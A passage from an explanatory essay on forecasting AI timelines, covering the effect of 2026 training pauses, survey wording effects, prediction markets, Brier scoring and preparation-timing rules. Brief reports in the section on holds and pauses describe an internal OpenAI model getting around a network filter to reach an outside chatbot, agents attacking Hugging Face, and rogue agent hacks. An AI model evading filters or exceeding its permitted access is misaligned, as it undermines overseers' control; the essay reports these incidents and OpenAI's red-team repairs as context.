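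The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate of the effect. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of the delay's length. The estimate depends on Anthropic's other research and development continuing. Its staff can keep looking for better algorithms, improving existing models and running smaller experiments, and the run that starts in January can use what they find.

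A simple calculation, much cruder than the project's model, shows how weeks can shrink to days. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as it is with the models Anthropic already has. Getting it D days late then delays later results by

D × (1 − 1/s).

With D at 42 days and s at 1.06, the delay is 2.4 days. If the new model would make research 25% faster, the delay is 8 days, and if it would double the pace, 21 days. If the dangerous capability can come only from this model, the delay is the full six weeks. Lifland's estimate is therefore plausible if the new model is one of many steps toward the capability, but much too low if the capability depends on this model in particular.

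Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and one reason to agree is that research has not continued as before. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. Amodei also wrote that smaller-scale research will recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time. That doesn't necessarily contradict Lifland, because dangerous capabilities may emerge from other work and could arrive nearly on schedule even if the next model comes out more than a month late.

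Amodei called the delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That gap also limits how much one company's delay can postpone the first time an event happens anywhere. If a rival is two weeks behind, a six-week delay at the leading company postpones it by two weeks at most.

But the rival may slow down too if it learns from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American models so closely. If American companies held back each model for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. A forecaster who treats different developers' dates as independent will overestimate how quickly another developer reaches the capability that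 the leader delayed.

A more basic objection is that outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the old starting date and the new one. The delay was also partly old news, because Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a new model. Anyone who adjusted a forecast in October should have changed it very little on 30 November.

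Lifland expects a larger effect from another Anthropic measure, a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. His median estimate is that, if Anthropic continued this practice while AI progress accelerates, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait is shorter than the pretraining delay but applies to every new model, and delaying the use of one model also delays the models it would have helped to build.

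### Holds and pauses in 2026

Companies and the US government held up AI models at several stages in 2026.

| What stopped | Who decided | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Anthropic's Mythos | Anthropic | February to June |
| Full public launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | "Coming weeks" from 26 June |
| Training of unreleased Anthropic models | Anthropic | Several weeks in summer |
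| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models | OpenAI | Two weeks, announced in August |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Announced in late September, no date given |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks from November |

The government's hold on GPT-5.6 applied only to its release. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, reports that two White House offices had raised concerns and that officials approved the first customers case by case. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out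 of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. This need not delay a release by 30 days if the laboratory still has a month of its own testing to do, because the government can examine the model at the same time.

After the evidence of 7 August about Astra's hacking abilities, OpenAI's safety framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. On 18 August the largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued. Sam Altman still expected new models soon and said that the pause would affect later releases, as 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. The pause was therefore a reason to change forecasts for those later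 releases rather than for the next one.

The September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when an internal OpenAI model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run went on for about two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, but disclosed this only on 23 October. Anyone who waited for the announcement would have thought the 11-day pause had lasted at least a month.

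During the same pause, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI wanted to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

These few cases can help forecast how long the next pause will last. OpenAI's training pauses lasted about two weeks, and Anthropic's summer pause lasted several weeks. The current delay in pretraining has not ended, so its full length is unknown. The hold on Mythos, which affected release rather than training, lasted about four months. A forecaster who hears of a new training pause might therefore expect it to last two to six weeks, with some chance of a longer one.

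The cases aren't independent, though. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links Anthropic's summer pause to two incidents reported in late July. OpenAI's August slowdown followed a July incident in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If another such incident occurs, several companies may pause at once.

Competition helps explain why the pauses are short. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that each week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers. Companies could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law may treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A long slowdown would therefore probably need government help.

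A permanent safeguard can delay work more than a pause does. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored model uses to run. If computing power were the only limit and the company had none to spare, a ten-week job would take up to 12 weeks. That delay of up to two weeks would be longer than the one caused by the September pause, and it would recur with every such job.

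### From a conditional forecast to an overall one

A forecast that assumes no slowdown covers only some of the possible futures. To get an overall forecast, a forecaster also needs the probability q of a slowdown and a forecast for that case:

F(t) = (1 − q) × F(t, no slowdown) + q × F(t, slowdown).

The review team gave its model a 30% chance of release by month 6 and a 10% chance by month 5. Suppose those figures assume no government hold, and the team now sees a 25% chance of a hold that would delay the release by a month. If the hold happens, the model comes out by month 6 only if it would otherwise have come out by month 5. The overall chance of release by month 6 is therefore 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10%, or 25%. If the past announcements used to estimate the 30% already included cases with government holds, this correction would count the risk of a hold twice.

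A bigger question may need more than two cases. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would likely arrive in 2027 if there were no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose "likely" means a 60% chance by the end of 2027. The next table adds two kinds of slowdown, with invented weights.

Two possible deliberate delays are an international pause of several years and a law, proposed by Amodei, that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that the law would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

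| | No slowdown | Waiting period | Long pause | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 55% | 35% | 10% | |
| Arrival by end of 2027 | 60% | 52% | 5% | 52% |
| Arrival by end of 2028 | 75% | 73% | 8% | 68% |
| Arrival by end of 2030 | 85% | 84% | 20% | 78% |
| Median date | October 2027 | December 2027 | June 2033 | December 2027 |

The overall chance for 2027 is 0.55 × 60% + 0.35 × 52% + 0.10 × 5%, or about 52%. Of the eight-point drop from 60%, the long pause causes about 5.5 points and the waiting period fewer than three, although the waiting period is more than three times as likely. A forecaster should therefore put most effort into estimating the chance of a long pause.

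The weights apply to the probabilities in each row, not to the median dates. The weighted average of the three medians is around the start of June 2028, more than five months later than the true overall median.

People disagree about how much weight to give a long pause. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. However, someone who wants a long pause can still think it unlikely. Raising the weight from 10% to 30%, with the extra 20 percentage points taken from the no-slowdown case, would lower the chance for 2027 from 52% to 41%.

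The assumption "if nobody slows AI down" can also mean either that intervention is ruled out or that nobody happens to intervene. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that without intervention, AI able to replace the best researchers has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. If someone could guarantee that nobody intervened, the chance would be 60%. But fast progress frightens people, so suppose it leads to a slowdown in 60% of cases, while slow progress does so in only 30%. Progress is then slow in most of the futures without intervention, and the chance across all the futures without intervention is 52%. The formula's no-slowdown case requires the 52%, so a forecaster should find out which meaning a published figure uses.

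The condition also has to state how large a slowdown counts. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay is far too small to count as substantial. The trend that forecasters extrapolate may already include short pauses, because Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training in the summer of 2026. Someone who projects the pace of those months forward and then subtracts a few weeks for similar pauses has counted them twice.

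## Dates given by experts, forecasters and markets, and how they turned out

The review team could also use a date that others have already published, such as a panel of experts or the traders on a prediction market. It would first have to check exactly what question they answered, because the wording can change the answer by decades.

### "By when?" and "how likely by then?"

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an experiment in the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. The survey asked when *high-level machine intelligence* would arrive, meaning the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the respondents received a list of years and gave the probability that it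 would arrive by each one. The other half received a list of probabilities and gave the number of years it would take to reach each one. The first group put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away.

Those two figures come from curves fitted to the answers, but the difference is just as visible in the raw medians published in a reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

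| Given a number of years, people answered | Given a probability, people answered |
|---|---|
| 10 years: 10% | 10%: 5 years |
| 20 years: 30% | 50%: 20 years |
| 40 years: 50% | 90%: 50 years |

At 20 years, the typical probability is 30% in one group and 50% in the other. Narrower questions produced a similar gap. When the researchers asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When they asked for the year with a 50% chance, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier.

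Grace and colleagues found in 2016, 2022 and 2023 that experts gave later dates when asked for the probability of an event by fixed years than when asked for the year it would reach a fixed probability, so the effect isn't limited to one sample. The cause is less clear. Experts may take a list that runs to 40 years as a sign that 40 years is a reasonable wait, or they may be reluctant to give a high probability for a date that feels close. The review team can guard against the effect by asking its experts both questions. An expert who gives a 30% chance of release by month 8 but also names month 8 as the median date has given two conflicting forecasts and should choose between them.

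People can also pay too little attention to the length of the window. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening within one year and, on another day, a 15% chance of happening within five. Those answers leave only 5 percentage points for the last four years, so the hazard (the chance of the event in a given year if it hasn't happened yet) falls from 10% in the first year to about 1.4% a year afterwards. A conference or a vote in the first year might explain the drop. Without a reason like that, the hazard would stay at 10% a year, which gives 41% over five years. In that case the forecaster probably answered "unlikely" both times without looking at the dates.

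The AI Impacts medians pass this test. With a constant hazard, a 10% probability over 10 years implies 19% over 20 and 34% over 40, and the respondents' answers rose faster than that. But each respondent saw all the windows together, which made it easy to keep the answers in order. Showing each window to a different group would be a harder test.

### Every task or every occupation

Another random group in the same survey forecast the *full automation of labour*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The survey's 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

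Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest job to automate may well lead someone to give a later date for all jobs.

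The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations has shrunk to 56 years in AI Impacts' newest survey, published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents gave 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. They answered in December 2024, more than 18 months before publication, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

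Quoting only one of the dates can make AI researchers' forecasts seem early or late. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one. He prefers to pool both questions and report a range, which for 2023 is a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling is reasonable because the two questions ought to have the same answer, but the result hides much disagreement. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

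The method of averaging also matters. Respondents' median answer for when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years because a few people gave enormous numbers. Extreme answers have less effect when probabilities are averaged, since none can exceed 100%, but they can still pull the mean away from the median. For the full automation of labour within 50 years, the mean probability was 25% and the median was 10%.

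### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more frequent survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members include AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and *superforecasters*, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, from April and May 2026.

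The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The experts' dates assume that this happens, and multiplying the probability attached to each date by 80% removes that assumption.

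| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The institute's heading gives the median as 2050, but the chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall median is around 2057, which is approximate because it comes from multiplying the medians of two separate answers. Respondents also estimated when the panel would agree rather than when the system would arrive, so their answers include a reporting lag of unknown length.

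Asking about a panel's future opinion can cause worse confusion. An earlier round asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who is sure that exactly 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that most of them will. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording, including in *Introducing LEAP*.

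Two questions in the eighth round concerned METR's 80% time horizon, and the wording seems to have mattered again. When asked how long the best horizon would be at the end of 2026, the median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April. That implies a doubling about every seven months, almost exactly the pace of 2019 to 2025, and at that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But when asked which year it would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030. The two medians may belong to different people, and some experts may expect a slowdown, but an expert who used one growth rate for both questions could not have given both median answers. The superforecasters' median answers, 3.5 hours and 2028, were closer to consistent.

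Most of the growth that the panel expected for 2026 had happened by 8 May, before the survey closed. That day, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

### Dates from market prices

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens by a stated date. A price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Each contract gives one point on F(t), the chance that the event has happened by time t, so a series of contracts with different dates gives a whole distribution. The prices below are invented.

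| Pays $1 if the release comes by | Price | Chance in this half-year | Chance if it hasn't happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 12 cents | 12% | 12% |
| December | 30 cents | 18% | 20% |
| June next year | 45 cents | 15% | 21% |
| December next year | 55 cents | 10% | 18% |
| Later or never | | 45% | |

The difference between neighbouring prices gives the chance that the event happens in that half-year. The median date is around September of next year, when the price would pass 50 cents. A contract with a later deadline should never cost less than an earlier one for the same event. If it did, a trader could buy the later one, sell the earlier one and keep the difference without risk, because the later contract pays whenever the earlier one does.

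Market prices for distant dates tend to be too low because traders can't use the money they put into a contract in the meantime. If interest rates are 5% and the platform pays no interest, a two-year contract that pays $1 if an event happens is worth only about 50 cents when the event has a 55% chance. Reading such prices directly as probabilities therefore gives a median date that is somewhat too late.

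The contracts must also be about the same event. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects several figures from early in the year: 9% for AGI by 2027 on the market Polymarket, 25% by 2029 on Metaculus, 40% by 2030 on the market Kalshi, and 50% by 2033 on Metaculus again. In this order they look like one curve, on which 2029 to 2030 carries 15 percentage points and the next three years together carry 10. But the Kalshi contract asks whether OpenAI will achieve AGI, which is harder than anyone achieving it. With a single definition, its price should be below the Metaculus curve, not above it. The bump around 2030 therefore comes from mixing questions. (TechBullion also gives 2040 as the survey date that Grace and colleagues put at 2047, so it would be wise to take the prices from the markets themselves.)

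### Scoring a dated forecast

A forecast of "30% by month 6" is neither right nor wrong when month 6 arrives, but it can be scored. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event has happened and 0 if it hasn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no release by month 6, the review team's 30% scores 0.09, and a forecaster who was certain of a release scores 1. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

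The team can score a whole distribution by computing this score at several cutoff dates and averaging the results. Its own forecast gives a 10% chance by month 5, 30% by month 6, 50% by month 8, 75% by month 12 and 90% by month 18. The table compares this forecast with those of three people who each name a single month and allow for no error.

| Forecast | Score if the release comes in month 10 | Average score if the team's probabilities are correct |
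|---|---|---|
| The team's distribution | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Month 6, for certain | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Month 8, for certain | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Month 12, for certain | 0.00 | 0.25 |

A single date can score better than a distribution on one release. The person who said month 12 gets a perfect score here because no cutoff falls between month 10 and month 12. Over many releases, a reasonably accurate distribution does better, because it loses only a little in the cases that the single date gets completely wrong. A badly placed distribution can still score worse than a good guess.

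Using every possible cutoff up to some final month H, instead of five, gives the *continuous ranked probability score*:

∫₀ᴴ (F(t) − 1[T ≤ t])² dt,

where 1[T ≤ t] is 1 once the event has happened and 0 before that. For a single date given with certainty, this is simply the number of months by which the date was wrong, as long as both dates fall before H.

### Why early arrivals fill the record

Suppose forecasters correctly give a 10% chance to each of 2,000 events, half with a one-year deadline and half with a ten-year deadline. After one year, about 100 of the one-year events have happened and the other 900 have missed their deadline. About ten of the ten-year events have happened, and the other 990 are still open. Someone who collects all the settled questions finds that 110 of 1,010 events happened, or 10.9%. The forecasters appear to have been slightly too cautious, although every forecast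 was correct. Among the ten-year questions alone, every settled one is about an event that happened.

Lehmann (2025) names this effect in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. A question about an unscheduled event can be settled early only if the event happens, because a "no" has to wait for the deadline. So until all the deadlines have passed, the settled questions include a disproportionate number of events that came early.

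Lehmann simulated 100,000 independent events with random dates and deadlines, and a forecaster who knew each event's true distribution. He checked the forecaster's record at ten moments. The forecasts looked too low at the first nine, and matched how often the events happened only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

He found the same bias in real forecasts from Metaculus. His data, from August 2024, contain 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 settled events. Only 35 of these events had a deadline after August 2024, and all 35 had happened, including the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul, whose deadline was in 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Adding only events that happened can't lower the frequency, but the size of the increase is informative because fewer than 2% of the questions caused it. Metaculus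 corrects for the bias in the track record it publishes.

The remedy is to score only questions whose original deadline has passed, even if that means discarding some with known answers, so the wait can be long. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California, which nobody can score under this rule until 2038. If the survey had given a probability for each year, researchers could already score the years that have passed. This is Lehmann's main argument for collecting full distributions. The review team's forecast includes cutoffs at months 5 and 6, which can be scored in month 7 whether or not the model is out. A forecast of only "90% by month 18" could not be scored until that deadline, unless the release came early.

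Lehmann also mentions that forecasters who are impatient for points have a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early date, because a forecast on an unscheduled event earns points sooner if the event comes early. Discarding questions afterwards doesn't correct this, because the forecasts have already changed.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have been settled. Four of those were about AI performance, and the table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

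| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four events depended on language models improving faster than people in 2022 expected, so the table is closer to one large mistake than to four. The superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the chance of all four happening only if the events were independent.

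The forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, although the experts did better on AI. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of many people's answers improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't clearly beat the trend. Part of the reason is that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so extending the trend will not always work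 this well. Even so, these results are a strong reason to extend the trend before asking for anyone's opinion.

### The 2025 survey

The research organisation Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so as a group they were far more confident of fast progress than most researchers.

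| Measure, for the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
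| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, partly because the survey was still open when OpenAI's model o3 appeared and raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. People who answered before o3 were about 30 percentage points too low on FrontierMath, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 too high.

An error in a forecast value can be converted into an error in timing. If the Cybench score rose steadily through the year, it passed the forecast level of 62% in late July. If revenue grew exponentially from the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI now estimates for the end of 2024, it passed the forecast $16 billion in early August. On these assumptions, both forecasts were about five months too late on a one-year horizon, although the first missed by 20 percentage points and the second by a factor of two. The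 SWE-Bench forecast was too early, since the score had not reached the predicted 88% by the end of the year.

The revenue forecast was low partly because the figure printed in the survey was out of date. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold.

Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated people. For revenue, only 58% did.

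The survey also included four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. OpenAI raised three of the ratings, for which the median forecasts had been 60%, 65% and, for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, only 30%. OpenAI deleted the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody can score that question.

Members of the AI Futures Project ranked 10th, 16th and 41st (Kokotajlo) among 413 forecasters, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, the respondents' median, and people who expected it later had nearly the same accuracy, so the 2025 results can't show which group is right about the long run. The post is therefore right to include "naively" when it says that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" put the world on course for the 2030 median. Similarly, the 2022 tournament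 found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about risks over the century.

### Forecasts for 2026 so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own forecasts and those of the expert panel and others. The next table combines his figures with the panel's.

| Forecast | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath at 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
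| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, at 14% in 2026 | Median expert | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic at $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July |
| Largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
| An unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054 | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | Solution published in September 2026 |

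The 33% programming result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is uncertain. A reader of the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 58%. Even the bottom of that range is above the median expert's 14%, though, and the institute will count at least 33% when it settles the question.

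The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd says formal validation could take several years, so a forecast that requires it would resolve later. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. In that round, 277 experts answered questions in August and September 2025, about a year before the solution (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

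This event is impressive but is weak evidence against that forecast. With a constant hazard rate, a 60% chance by 2040 implies about a 6% chance in the first year. If a perfectly calibrated panel gives that forecast for 20 different events, about one of them should happen within a year. People will write about that one while the other 19 questions are still open.

Todd himself had given the solution a 7% chance by December 2027. He says his forecasts were too slow mainly because he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between that trend and the old one, and AI progress stayed on the faster trend. But his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high, and he correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

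### Does selection explain the pattern?

Measured capabilities have often come earlier than forecasters expected, while promised products have tended to come late. Lehmann's bias could explain why capabilities appear to come early, since spectacular early arrivals are recorded first.

Applying his remedy removes the most dramatic examples: the Olympiad gold medal, the Millennium Prize problem and the 2030 figure for FrontierMath. Those forecasts can be checked now only because AI was early. Forecasts for the end of 2026 can't be checked for a few more weeks. That leaves eight forecasts of benchmark scores by dates that have passed, three from the 2022 tournament and five from the 2025 survey. AI did clearly better than expected on five, about as expected on two and worse on one. Selection therefore exaggerates how early AI has been, but it doesn't explain all of the effect.

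The choice of questions could still bias the result in a way that Lehmann's rule doesn't fix. Survey designers pick benchmarks that people are talking about, and people talk about benchmarks on which AI is improving, so a test on which AI made no progress would be unlikely to be included.

The website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had judged five, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four predictions that failed include that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five cases chosen for their loudness can't give a general success rate, but they show how someone could use real forecasts from the same years to argue that AI always arrives later than predicted.

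The two halves of the pattern also differ in who gives the date. Companies announce product dates, and outsiders with no control over the work forecast benchmark scores. Company leaders' forecasts of capabilities help separate the effect of who gives the date from the effect of what it is for. Todd judges that these forecasts were slightly too early, and that what the leaders expected in six months took six to 18. That is a slip ratio of 1 to 3, similar to those for promised products. This is one writer's summary and not a systematic count, but it suggests that who gives the date matters at least as much as whether the date is for a capability or a product.

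The outsiders' revenue forecasts also fit this explanation. The 2025 survey's median was about five months late, even though revenue comes from selling products and isn't itself a capability. The psychology students described earlier made the same mistake about other people's work. But outsiders were much too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so they don't always forecast too late. Language models were on an unusually steep trend, and people who expected it to flatten were wrong for several years in a row.

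The review team should therefore keep using slip ratios for a laboratory's own dates. When a panel forecasts a test score, the team should first extend the trend and, if the panel's number is lower, ask why. For example, if the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months from METR's figure of 3.1 hours in May 2026, it will reach eight hours around November 2026. Even a doubling time of seven months gives early 2027. The median expert's date of 2030 would require a sharp slowdown, so the team should adopt it only if it can name a reason for one.

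## How uncertainty about the date should change a decision

The review team gives the model a 10% chance of being released by month 5, 30% by month 6, 50% by month 8, 75% by month 12 and 90% by month 18. The team needs three months to hire reviewers and build its tests, which is its *lead time*. If it starts too early, it pays reviewers who have nothing to review. If it starts too late, people will be using a model that no outsider has examined. The best starting date depends on the forecast and on how bad each mistake would be compared with the other.

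### When each month has a price

Suppose each month of early readiness costs a and each month of lateness costs b. Let r be the date on which the team will be ready, and consider moving it one day later. If the release hasn't happened by then, which has a probability of 1 − F(r), the team saves a day of idleness. If it has, which has a probability of F(r), the team adds a day of lateness. Moving the date is worthwhile as long as

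a(1 − F(r)) > bF(r).

The saving and the loss balance when

F(r) = a/(a + b).

The team should therefore be ready on the date when the chance that the release has already happened reaches a/(a + b). Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

If being late is nine times as bad as being idle, a/(a + b) is 1/10. The chance of a release reaches 10% at month 5, so the team should start in month 2 and be ready by month 5. If the two are equally bad, the fraction is 1/2, and the team should start in month 5 and be ready by month 8, the median date.

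The next table shows how much more each choice costs, on average, than the best one. The unit is the cost of one idle month.

| Ready by month | Extra cost if lateness costs nine times as much | Extra cost if both cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 28 | 1.0 |

A team that doesn't know which column applies can aim for month 5 or 6 and lose at most the equivalent of one idle month in either case. Month 8 is the best choice in the right-hand column but a bad one in the left. The team therefore needs only a rough idea of whether being late is much worse than being idle, not a precise value of b.

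The team's own preparation can also run late. Suppose it is equally likely to take three months or five. The rule still works if the team applies it to the latest start date that would leave it ready in time, which is the release date minus the preparation time. With b nine times a, the team should start almost immediately, at about month 0.2. If it used the average preparation time of four months instead, it would start at month 1.

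### When one late day is enough

Sometimes the length of the delay hardly matters. If thieves copy a model's weights before the company has secured them, the company loses as much by being a day late as by being a year late. Let K be that loss, and suppose the theft has not happened by date r. Staying unprepared a little longer saves money at the rate a. It also exposes the company to the loss K at the monthly hazard rate h(r). Waiting is worthwhile while a is greater than h(r)K, so the company should be ready when

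h(r) = a/K.

If the review team faces such a loss, and it is 20 times the cost of an idle month, the team should be ready when the hazard reaches 5% a month. In its forecast the hazard is 2% a month until month 5 and 22% in the month after, so the team should again be ready at month 5. If the loss is 100 times the cost of an idle month, the threshold is 1%. The hazard is above that from the beginning, so the team should have been ready at month 0 and has to start at once.

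The formula gives a starting date only if the hazard rises. If the hazard is constant, the decision is the same every month, and the team should be ready now if the hazard is above a/K and should not prepare otherwise. If the hazard starts above a/K and then falls, the team should be ready immediately and stand down when the hazard has fallen to a/K.

### If the event may never come

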